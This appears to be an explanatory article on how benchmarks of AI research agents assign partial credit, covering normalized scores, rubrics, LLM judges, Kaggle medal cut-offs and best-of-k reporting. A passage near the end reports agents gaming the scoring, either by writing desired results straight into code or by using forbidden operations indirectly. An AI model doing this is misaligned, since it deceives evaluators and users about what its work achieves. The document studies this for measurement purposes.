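# Partial credit and rubric scoring in benchmarks of AI agents doing machine learning research

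## What a partial score is meant to measure

Benchmarks of AI research agents are sets of tasks that test how well an AI system can do machine learning research. A task might be to speed up a training script, build a model that predicts well on new data, or repeat a published paper's experiments from scratch. An *agent* here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line. It can write code, execute it, read the output and try again until it stops or its time runs out. Its *submission* is everything it hands in for grading, such as code, logs, predictions and sometimes a whole paper.

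Most benchmarks of language models grade answers as right or wrong. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a reference answer, and 20.9% on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. Exact matching is poorly suited to research. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human expert would need at least several days to replicate one of the papers in its benchmark. Pass/fail grading would give the same score to an attempt that went wrong on the last afternoon and one that never got started.

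### When nearly everything fails, or nearly everything passes

A pass rate separates agents best when they pass some tasks and fail others. If an agent passes a share *s* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of that share (the usual size of its chance error) is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). If one agent passes one of 50 tasks and another passes two, their pass rates are 2% and 4%, with standard errors of about 2 and 3 percentage points. The second agent's pass rate is twice the first's, but a single lucky run could account for the difference.

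In *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a Mac desktop, UI-TARS-72B-DPO and UI-TARS-1.5-7B each passed two of 140 tasks (1.4%). When scored by the checkpoints they reached, the first got 12.9% and the second got 8.9%.

Benchmarks can also fail to distinguish between models at the top of the scale. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are within chance error of each other and close to the highest level observed. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined were saturated. When the leading models' scores are close together but low, the paper calls this stagnation, because the task is still unsolved and later models' scores may spread out again.

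Partial credit spreads out the scores, but the lowest ones can be misleading. Some checkpoints in *MacAgentBench* only confirm that the agent left existing files alone, so even set-ups that never finish a task score a little above zero. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave agents 82 tasks modelled on the work of a research intern, with about six automatic checks per task. Failed attempts still passed between 52% and 66% of their checks on average, depending on the agent. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that many failures were near misses, but the averages are also consistent with many of the checks being easy.

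### Where the partial credit comes from

Some tasks come with a natural unit, such as seconds of running time or accuracy on held-out data. The result in that unit is the *raw score*. To average over tasks with different units, the benchmark's makers use two fixed points to rescale it to a *normalized score*. RE-Bench, for instance, sets zero at the working but weak solution that the agent starts from and one at a strong solution by the benchmark's makers. Partial credit then measures how far the agent has moved between those points. It is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it depends on the choice of scale. If a script takes 100 seconds at the start and 20 seconds in the strong solution, an agent that gets it down to 60 seconds has come half the way in seconds but about a third of the way on a logarithmic scale.

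Credit can also be based on rank among human competitors. MLE-bench takes old contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and checks whether the agent's result would have earned a medal. Rank helps outsiders interpret a raw score, since they may not know whether an accuracy of 0.94 is good until they learn that nine entrants in ten did worse. But rank depends on who entered, so a medal in a contest with few entrants may take less skill than a middling place in a crowded one.

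When research output can't be measured or ranked by a single number, the benchmark's makers write a *rubric*, a list or tree of requirements, and a grader decides how far the submission meets each one. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark of command-line agents, gives the usual formula: if requirement *i* has weight *wᵢ* and the submission earns *sᵢ* on it, between 0 and 1, the score is Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*. PaperBench scores replications of papers this way. Replicating a paper means matching its results, but Starace and colleagues also included requirements for writing and running the code so that scores would rise in small steps as agents improve. They found that a human expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission, so they used an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the submission against the rubric.

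### Three questions that one percentage can blur

Someone who reads that an agent scored 50% may want to know how far it gets on a typical task, how often it finishes, or how much of its output a person could keep.

Agents that make the same average progress can easily differ in how often they finish a task. If one agent completes half of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest, while another gets halfway through every task and completes none, both average 50% progress, but their completion rates are 50% and zero.

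Real agents show milder versions of this. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 83.4% of the checks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 80.7%, with the same agent software around both models. But DeepSeek finished more of the tasks, 57.1% against 54.4%. The difference in finished tasks is about two out of 82, with one attempt at each, so it could be luck. Even so, which model ranks first in these results depends on which of the two measures a benchmark reports.

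Many benchmark makers therefore prefer *all-or-nothing grading*, in which a submission counts only if every required item passes. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior-level software engineering, the grading software also computes a score with partial credit, but the public leaderboard ranks models by pass rate alone. Wang and colleagues also use the pass rate as their headline result because, they argue, partial credit rewards attempts that look reasonable but end in a wrong result. In one of their tasks, the agent had to review a manuscript with made-up data, in which the trailing decimal digits of all the results were identical. Nearly every agent listed smaller flaws and missed this one. If a rubric gave equal credit for finding the fraud and each of four minor problems, a review that missed only the fraud would score 80%, which would overstate its quality.

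A benchmark can combine partial credit with strict requirements. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, agents earn partial credit, but failing any mandatory requirement sets the whole score to zero. The results table reports both the average score and the rate of full passes. Adding a pass mark to a benchmark afterwards does not work. *AgentTime* (2026), which compares agents across 18 benchmarks, lists PaperBench among those without a pass mark and does not add one, because any mark chosen now "would also be picked after the grades were known".

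The number of tries also complicates the finishing rate. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that one success under good conditions shows that an agent can do a task, but not what to expect from a typical attempt. They add that a low score may come from an obstacle unrelated to ability, such as a rate limit on a web service.

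### Two drafts at 50%

How much of the agent's work a person could keep is the hardest of these to infer from a score. Suppose a paper compares two training methods on four datasets, and the rubric for replicating it has 24 equally weighted items. Each dataset has three items for writing and running the code and three for matching the published results.

Draft A covers two of the four datasets. The code is clean, the results match, and a note lists what is missing. It passes 12 items, or 50%. Draft B covers all four, with complete tables and plots, but an early step in the data preparation leaks test examples into the training set. The code reads well and runs without an error, so B passes its 12 items for writing and running. Every accuracy figure is too high, so B fails the 12 items for results and also scores 50%.

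A competent researcher would need 40 hours to do the job from nothing. Draft A takes two hours to review and 18 to finish, which saves 20 hours. Draft B takes four hours to review, after which the researcher knows that the figures are wrong but not why. Tracing the leak, rerunning all the experiments and rechecking the tables takes another 41 hours, so the researcher ends up five hours worse off than without the draft. The researcher would have deleted B immediately had they known this, but they only find out after most of those hours have passed.

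The quantity in this example is *reuse value*: the time a draft saves a person, after review and repair, compared with starting from nothing. As a formula,

reuse value = time from nothing − (review time + repair time),

where *repair time* is what a competent person needs to turn the draft into usable work. It can be negative.

The word "usable" matters in that definition. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts it because it looks good and finishes in six. The second analyst saved more time but left both errors in the brief for someone else to deal with. Lijo concludes that time saved means little unless one also counts the errors that get through. This applies to Draft B, where the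 leak might have stayed in if the inflated figures had happened to be close to the published ones.

An existing calculation comes close to reuse value. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected professional tasks from 44 occupations and estimated the expected time for an expert who tries a model's draft first as

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's running time, *R* the expert's review time, *H* the time to do the task by hand, and *w* the share of drafts that graders preferred to a human expert's work. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. With GPT-4o, whose drafts won 12.5% of the time, the expert lost about an hour per task. With GPT-5, at 39.0%, the expert saved about three quarters of an hour. Both models are old now, but the review term has not gone away: Lijo works out that on these numbers even flawless drafts from GPT-5 would make the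 expert only 3.6 times faster.

The calculation undervalues losing drafts because it assumes that the expert throws them all away and starts again, so Draft A would count for nothing. Yet when Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". The calculation is also too favorable in another respect, because it leaves out the harm from errors that the reviewer misses.

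### Checking the grader

A rubric score's reliability depends on how accurately its items are graded. The standard check is to have a human expert grade the same items as the LLM judge. In the invented table below, the expert and the judge have each graded 100 rubric items for one submission.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge passes | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 48 | 52 |
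| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 84 of the 100 items, an accuracy of 0.84. *Precision* is the share of the judge's passes that the expert also passes, which is 36/48, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the expert's passes that the judge also passes, which is 36/40, or 0.90. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.82.

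The *false-positive rate* is the share of the expert's fails that the judge passes, here 12/60, or 0.20. It is the most direct measure of *leniency*, a judge's tendency to pass items that a human expert would fail. Leniency inflates scores most when submissions are weak. In the table, the judge's mistakes raise the submission's score from 40% to 48%. If the expert passed only 10 items of 100, a judge with the same recall and false-positive rate would pass 9 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90. The score would be 27% instead of 10%, and precision would drop to 0.33.

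*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. It is (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if both graders kept their pass rates but assigned passes at random. In the table, *pₑ* is 0.48 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.504, and kappa is 0.68. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. A common convention, which *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites, is to require at least 0.60 between human annotators, though many texts recommend 0.80.

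Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. If an expert passes 5 items of 100 and a judge fails all 100, they agree on 95% of items, but kappa is zero. Kappa can also understate agreement. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their permissions, one judge had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation and −0.01 on a type that hardly ever occurred, where a few disagreements were enough to lower it that far. It is safer to look at the counts as well.

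### Agreement, consistency and validity

All of these statistics measure agreement with an expert, whereas *consistency* is whether a judge gives the same grade when it grades the same submission again. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small language models each scored 300 answers three times. They repeated their own score exactly on 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.275 and 0.340, and ran 23 and 9.5 points too high on a 100-point scale. The nine human raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them does not explain the low correlations. The judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are far weaker than current ones, so the gap between consistency and agreement with humans is probably not the same size for current judges.

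Agreement between different judges is only a somewhat better test than repeating the same judge. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic classify students' mistakes in mathematics lessons. The models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.755 to 0.781, but with the human consensus at only 0.524 to 0.597. Two trained human raters agreed with each other at only 0.588 before they discussed their differences. The extra agreement among the models presumably comes from habits they share, so a second LLM judge that confirms the first is weaker evidence than it seems.

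The choice of human raters also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same texts by a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' ratings.

Bean and colleagues define *validity* as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about what the benchmark's makers set out to measure. A judge could match the best expert on every item and still give Draft A and Draft B 50% each. Those scores would be a valid measure of how many of the paper's listed requirements the agent met, but a poor measure of how many hours each draft would save. Of the benchmark papers in the review, 53.4% offered any evidence that their scores supported their claims.

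## RE-Bench: scoring between a starting and a reference solution

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. Each task should take a human expert about eight hours. The agent gets a goal and a working but weak starting solution, and a program computes the score without anyone having to read the code.

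*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks and their scoring rules. In two of the tasks, the raw score is the logarithm of the running time. In one, the agent speeds up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) without changing what the script does. In the other, it writes a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, that computes running totals over 100 billion inputs.

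Three tasks use loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. In one, the agent repairs a model whose word representations are in the wrong order. In another, it builds a text model without using division or exponentiation. The raw score for both is log(loss − 1.5), so a drop in loss from 2.5 to 2.0 counts as much as one from 2.0 to 1.75, because each halves the distance to 1.5. In the third task, the agent may run only small training experiments and must predict the best settings for a run at least 50 times larger. The raw score is the loss those settings produce plus the error in the agent's forecast of that loss.

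In one of the last two tasks, the agent turns GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into a chatbot. The raw score is the share of comparisons the chatbot wins against two other models, as judged by a language model. In the other task, the agent writes software that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems, and the raw score is the share of 175 unseen problems solved.

### From seconds to a score

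The normalized score puts these units on a common scale:

(result − start) / (reference − start),

where *start* and *reference* are the raw scores of the starting and reference solutions. Suppose a script takes 300 seconds at the start and 200 seconds in the reference solution. A run of 250 seconds scores (250 − 300)/(200 − 300) = 0.50. The formula works for units where lower is better, because the minus signs cancel.

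On a logarithmic scale, the same run scores log(300/250)/log(300/200), or about 0.45. This fits RE-Bench's speed tasks because their raw score is already a logarithm. It gives equal credit for equal ratios, so going from 300 to 150 seconds counts as much as going from 150 to 75. A third option is to ignore the reference solution and report the percentage reduction from the starting time, which here is 50/300, or 16.7%.

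An agent that makes the starting solution worse scores below 0. A run of 330 seconds would score −0.30 on the linear scale. The reference is a strong solution that the benchmark's makers wrote, but an agent can beat it and score above 1. A run of 150 seconds would score 1.50 on the linear scale and 1.71 on the logarithmic one.

These extremes make averages harder to interpret. An agent that scores 1.5 on one task and 0.5 on another averages 1.0, the same as an agent that matches the reference on both. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents tune the settings of training runs, uses the linear formula but limits every score to between −1 and 1. The paper explains that scores otherwise swing too widely on tasks where the two fixed points are close together.

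### How the reference and the scale change a ranking

The distance between the starting and reference solutions implicitly affects how much an improvement on each task counts toward the average. Suppose agents P and Q attempt both the script above and a classifier with a starting accuracy of 60% and a reference accuracy of 80%. P gets the script down to 220 seconds (0.80) and the classifier up to 64% (0.20), for an average of 0.50. Q reaches 260 seconds (0.40) and 70% (0.50), for an average of 0.45.

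Suppose the benchmark's makers had found a reference solution for the script that takes 100 seconds. P's score on the script drops to 0.40 and Q's to 0.20, which halves P's lead on that task. The averages become 0.30 for P and 0.35 for Q, so Q leads, although neither agent did anything differently.

The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking, especially where large speed-ups are possible. Suppose two scripts both start at 300 seconds and have reference solutions that take 30 seconds. Agent X brings both down to 165 seconds, while Agent Y gets one down to 57 seconds and leaves the other unchanged. On the linear scale X averages 0.50 and Y 0.45, but on the logarithmic scale X averages 0.26 and Y 0.36. X is better for someone who runs both scripts equally often and pays by the second, because it saves 270 seconds in total against Y's 243, but Y is better for someone looking for an agent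 that can find a fivefold speed-up.

### METR's pass mark

METR includes RE-Bench in a larger set of tasks for estimating *time horizons*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time people need to complete tasks at which the agent succeeds half of the time. The calculation requires each attempt to count as a success or a failure, so Kwa and colleagues convert the graded scores to pass or fail. The pass mark for each RE-Bench task is the average score of the human experts who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

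They then treat every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and fit the curve

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the agent's time horizon and *β* the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

A pass therefore means that the agent did at least as well as experts do on average in a working day, which may be well short of the reference solution. The experts could use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised their scores. When results are uneven, the average can also be higher than most experts' scores. If five experts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, the pass mark is 0.5 and three of the five fail. The pass mark also depends on the scale used for averaging. For two human runs of 100 and 400 seconds, the ordinary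 average is 250 seconds, but averaging on a log scale gives 200 seconds, so an agent's run of 220 seconds would pass only with the ordinary average.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a dataset drawn from METR's public run logs, lists the pass rates of individual models:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% |
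| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25.0% |
| o3 | 19.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4% |

These rates probably come from modest numbers of attempts, since 38 passes in 39 attempts would give 97.4%. The numbers are still large enough to separate the top two models. GPT-5.3-Codex's rank below the older GPT-5 is harder to interpret. Chance could explain the difference, and so could the software around the models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of the five models METR compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on its old software platform than on the one that replaced it.

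The list stops at Claude Opus 4.6, and several stronger models have since come out. The pass mark could hardly separate them, because a model that passes 97% of the time has almost no room to improve. The rest of the collection also has few hard tasks left. METR wrote in January 2026 that the latest models failed relatively few of its 228 tasks, and that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. RE-Bench is still in the collection, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page, calls time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

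A model that averages 0.7 and one that averages 1.4 may both pass every time, but their graded scores could still distinguish them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses graded scores to check whether a model is close to being able to speed up or automate AI research to a dangerous degree, comparing an aggregate RE-Bench score with an alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro improved on its predecessors, especially in shortening the fine-tuning script and predicting settings for the larger training run, but its aggregate score was still substantially below the threshold. METR's pass mark and Google's threshold serve different purposes, so a model can pass many attempts by METR's standard and still be far from Google's threshold.

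### Four other places to put zero and one

Several newer benchmarks ask agents to match or improve on published research, and each has its own formula.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took the code of five conference papers from 2025, removed the method that each paper had introduced, and left in the older methods that its authors had compared it with. The agent has to come up with something better than the older methods. Its score is simply

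result / reference,

where the reference is the result of the missing method.

Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, set 20 tasks from published papers and provide no starting code at all. Their formula is

(*φ*(result) − *φ*(worst)) / (*φ*(published best) − *φ*(worst)), with *φ*(*s*) = −log₁₀|*s* − optimum|.

Here *worst* is the lowest score any agent got on the task in any run, and *optimum* is the best conceivable value, such as an accuracy of 1. Raising accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much to the score as raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, because both cut the remaining error by a factor of ten.

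Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026), in *DeltaML-Bench*, use the percentage improvement over a published result on 48 tasks:

100 × (result − baseline) / baseline,

with the sign reversed where lower is better. Any result that fails to beat the baseline scores 0.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, ask agents to invent a better version of one component of a machine learning system, such as an optimizer. Each of the 140 tasks comes with at least three human-designed methods. The worst of them marks 0 and the best marks 0.5. If the measure has a natural limit, the score is

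((result − worst) / (limit − worst))^*γ*,

with the exponent *γ* chosen so that the best human method lands on 0.5. If there is no limit, the score is 2σ((result − worst)/*λ*) − 1, with *λ* = (best − worst)/ln 3, which climbs towards 1 without reaching it.

The table below applies all of these to the invented script. It uses 300 seconds for the start, baseline or worst method, 200 seconds for the reference or best method, and zero seconds for the limit. Higher is better on all of ResearchGym's main measures, so its column uses speed instead of time.

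| Running time | Linear | AIRS-Bench | ResearchGym | DeltaML-Bench | MLS-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0% | 0 |
| 250 seconds | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 16.7% | 0.32 |
| 200 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33.3% | 0.50 |
| 150 seconds | 1.50 | 1.71 | 1.33 | 50.0% | 0.65 |

ResearchGym's scores look high because its scale gives credit for performance that existed before the agent started. The next table shows how much this matters, using the results Garikaparthi and colleagues report for an agent built on GPT-5. For each paper, it lists the ratio and the score under RE-Bench's linear formula, with the strongest older method as the starting point. Both use the best of three runs on the first measure they list for that paper.

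| Subject of the paper | Agent | Older method | Missing method | Ratio | Linear score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Continual learning | 80.42 | 86.75 | 88.01 | 0.91 | −5.0 |
| Materials science text | 41.85 | 84.40 | 85.35 | 0.49 | −44.8 |
| Image and text search | 58.95 | 60.65 | 63.35 | 0.93 | −0.6 |
| Explaining time series | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 | 1.27 | 9.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 | 0.34 | −2.8 |
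| Average | | | | 0.79 | −8.8 |

The ratio puts the agent most of the way to the published results, while the linear formula puts its average far below zero, mainly because of one task. Limiting scores to between −1 and 1, as AgentHPOBench does, would make the average −0.53. The ratio doesn't show that the agent did worse than the code it was given on four of these five measures. But the linear formula is a poor fit too, because the older methods are nearly as good as the missing ones. On the time-series task, the two differ by 0.015, about as much as the older method's results vary from run to run (a standard deviation of 0.013), so the 9.4 comes from dividing by a difference close to noise. RE-Bench avoids most of this problem by starting from a deliberately weak solution.

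The weak point of AIRS-Bench's formula is that it sets zero at the worst recorded run, so an agent's score depends on which other agents took part. Suppose the best published accuracy is 0.90, the worst recorded run got 0.50, and an agent reaches 0.80. That agent scores 0.57. If a new agent then gets 0.10, the first agent's score rises to 0.68. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same worst run.

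The logarithm can also make the normalized score infinite. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a newer research agent, reports this on one language task, where a run reached an accuracy of exactly 1. According to the paper, such perfect results usually come from unfair solutions.

Lupidi and colleagues count failed runs as 0, and more than 40% of the runs in their tests failed. One of the two highest-scoring agents averaged 0.40 and produced a valid submission 80% of the time, so its valid submissions averaged about 0.5. They also rated the agents with Elo, the chess rating system, which is based only on which of two agents did better on a task. The ratings therefore don't depend on the scale or its fixed points, but they also don't show how much better an agent did. An agent built on o3-mini had the highest Elo rating of the 14 agents but came third on the normalized score, about 0.01 behind.

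The largest possible percentage improvement in DeltaML-Bench differs from task to task. One task starts from a score of 93.9 out of 100 for spotting defects in industrial products, so no agent can improve it by more than 6.5%. On a task that measures error, an agent could in principle improve the score by 100%. The same result can also give different percentages depending on whether the task measures accuracy or error. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% is a 5.6% improvement, but the equivalent drop in error rate, from 10% to 5%, is a 50% improvement. A few tasks with large possible gains can therefore dominate the average. When Moukpe and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent 12 hours per run instead of six, the share of runs that beat the baseline rose from 33.9% to 49.0%, but the average improvement went from 10.3% to 10.1%.

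MLS-Bench tests each new method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and combines the scores with a geometric mean. A method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.40, while an ordinary average would give 0.57. A zero in any setting makes the whole task score zero. This lowers the scores of methods that work only in the setting where the agent developed them.

### The best of several attempts

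Agents' scores vary a lot between runs, so benchmark makers often report *best-of-k*, the highest score in *k* independent runs. In ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent averaged 0.39 per run and 0.76 when Garikaparthi and colleagues counted only the best of three. The agent beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs.

Best-of-*k* scoring can also change which agent looks better. On a task in *AIRA_2* about working out what a pronoun refers to, the paper's own agent reached an accuracy of 0.913 in its best run and 0.909 on average. A comparison agent reached 0.915 in its best run but averaged 0.694. The comparison agent is slightly ahead on best runs, but the paper's agent would be a much better choice for anyone who could do only one run.

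If each run independently has a chance *p* of passing, the chance that at least one of *k* runs passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 20% chance per run, three runs have a 49% chance of producing at least one pass. Applying this formula to the average pass rate of a whole benchmark overstates the benefit of extra runs, because an agent tends to pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones each time.

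Both DeltaML-Bench set-ups use 24 hours per task, either as four runs of six hours or as two of 12. At a success rate of 33.9% per run, the four shorter runs would solve between 34% and 81% of the tasks at least once, depending on how the successes are spread over the tasks. At 49.0% per run, the two longer runs would solve between 49% and 74%. A single 12-hour run is clearly more likely to succeed than a six-hour one, but the per-run rates are not enough to determine which set-up solves more tasks.

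A best-of-*k* score is useful to someone who can tell which run was best. On RE-Bench's speed tasks, anyone can do this by timing the scripts. For a predictive model, the user has to choose by a validation score, computed on data not used for training, and hope that the score holds up on new data.

In one set of experiments, choosing changes by validation score worked almost as well as choosing them by the hidden test score. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, ran an agent on AIRS-Bench that proposed 15 changes at each step. The agent averaged 0.684 when it picked one at random, 0.748 when it tried all 15 and kept the one with the best validation score, and 0.759 when the hidden test score was used to choose instead. Trying all 15 took far more computing time, which Foster and colleagues did not count against the agent's 24-hour limit.

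### What a score of 0.5 is worth to a user

A score around 0.5 on a RE-Bench speed task reflects a practical benefit more directly than most rubric scores do, because it means that the agent produced a working program that is faster than the starting one. If the script now takes 250 seconds instead of 300, a lab that runs it a thousand times saves about 14 hours of computing.

The score is a weaker measure of how much of a person's work the agent has done. An expert might get the script down to 250 seconds in the first hour and spend the other seven getting it to 200. The agent's draft then saves about an hour, minus the time needed to review it. If cutting the last 50 seconds requires a different approach, the expert may end up replacing the agent's code, and the draft saves no time.

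The score also doesn't show whether the agent followed the task's rules. Kwa and colleagues note that in the task that restricts operations, models sometimes use forbidden ones indirectly, in ways the automatic check cannot detect. They say this does not meaningfully affect their results, but a user who needed the restriction would have to throw that code away. Cheating can be much more common. Moukpe and colleagues found that agents gamed the scoring in up to 47.9% of runs with one kind of agent software, for example by writing the desired result directly into the code, and in no runs with the other kind.

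On other scales, 0.5 may reflect no progress. MLS-Bench gives agents the full code of the human-designed methods, so an agent that submitted the best one unchanged would score about 0.5. In ResearchGym, even a score near 1 can reflect no progress. On the continual-learning paper, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 scored 0.985 and Codex with GPT-5.2 scored 0.979, but the strongest method already in the repository scores about 0.99. Despite their similar scores, Claude Code produced valid results for all of the paper's sub-tasks and Codex for 17% of them.

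Kwa and colleagues also tried a scale based on how much work a user would still have to do. They gave agents real issues from one of METR's software projects, and the project's maintainers graded the solutions. A solution got 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. Unlike a 0.25 on RE-Bench, a 0.25 on this scale describes a nearly usable draft.

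Even then, the time saved depends on who uses the draft. One of these issues took a maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. If a correct draft takes 20 minutes to review, it saves the contractor about an hour but adds 15 minutes to the maintainer's work.

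## MLE-bench: scoring by Kaggle medal cut-offs

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. It scores agents against the results of human competitors, whereas RE-Bench depends on a reference solution that someone has to write.

In a Kaggle competition, the organizers publish training examples with the answers and test examples without them. Teams predict the missing answers and upload them as a file. During the competition, Kaggle scores each upload on part of the test data and shows the results on a public leaderboard. The rest of the test data determines the final ranking, which appears on the private leaderboard. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found that some submissions had overfitted to the public leaderboard, meaning that teams had tuned their models to that part of the test data. *MLE-bench* therefore compares agents with the private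 leaderboard.

An agent in MLE-bench gets the description and data of a Kaggle competition, and 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. It submits a single table of predictions. A program scores the table on the competition's own measure, such as accuracy, and looks up where that score would have placed among the human teams. The agent can check the format of its file any number of times, without seeing a score.

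Chan and colleagues chose the competitions by hand and sorted them by difficulty. In the 22 easiest, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. Many papers use only these 22, known as MLE-bench Lite, because the full set is expensive to run.

### The medal cut-offs

Kaggle's medal rules depend on the number of teams:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
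|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

The 0.2% adds one gold medal for every 500 teams. MLE-bench applies these rules to all 75 competitions, including some for which Kaggle never awarded medals.

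A medal reflects only a roughly similar achievement in every competition, although Chan and colleagues say the cut-offs vary to make medals comparable. Finishing in the top 40% earns bronze in a competition with 240 teams but no medal in one with 1,200. Finishing in the top 10% earns gold in a competition with 50 teams but only bronze in one with 1,200.

MLE-bench's main result is the *any-medal rate*, the share of attempts that reach at least the bronze cut-off. In a competition with 1,200 teams, bronze ends at rank 120, silver at rank 60 and gold at rank 12. The table shows the credit that different ranks earn and their percentile ranks, where first place is 100 and last place is 0.

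| Rank among 1,200 | Medal | Credit in the any-medal rate | Percentile rank |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Gold | 1 | 100.0 |
| 12 | Gold | 1 | 99.1 |
| 60 | Silver | 1 | 95.1 |
| 120 | Bronze | 1 | 90.1 |
| 121 | None | 0 | 90.0 |
| 600 | None | 0 | 50.0 |
| 1,200 | None | 0 | 0.0 |

Ranks 1 to 120 all earn the same credit, and lower ranks earn none. Each attempt is therefore pass or fail, and partial credit appears only in the average over competitions. An agent with medals in 30 of the 75 competitions scores 40%, whether it narrowly missed bronze in the other 45 or never produced a valid file.

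### From 16.9% to 76%

The best agent in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview with a scaffold (the software around the model) called AIDE, earned a medal in 16.9% of attempts. AIDE has the model draft several programs, debug the ones that crash and keep improving the best one.

Results are now more than four times as high. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a written list of what might be limiting its results and runs experiments to test each possibility. It earned medals in 70.7% of the competitions in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a lightweight model, did all of the coding, so current models can probably score higher. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) came within half a percentage point of the 24-hour result.

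The table gives some of the results that Chen and colleagues compare, with the 2024 result added.

| Agent | Main model | Hours | Gold | Any medal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 25.3% | 76.0% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 | 24.0% | 70.7% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | 33.8% | 62.7% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 19.6% | 56.4% |
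| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | 31.1% | 56.0% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 9.4% | 16.9% |

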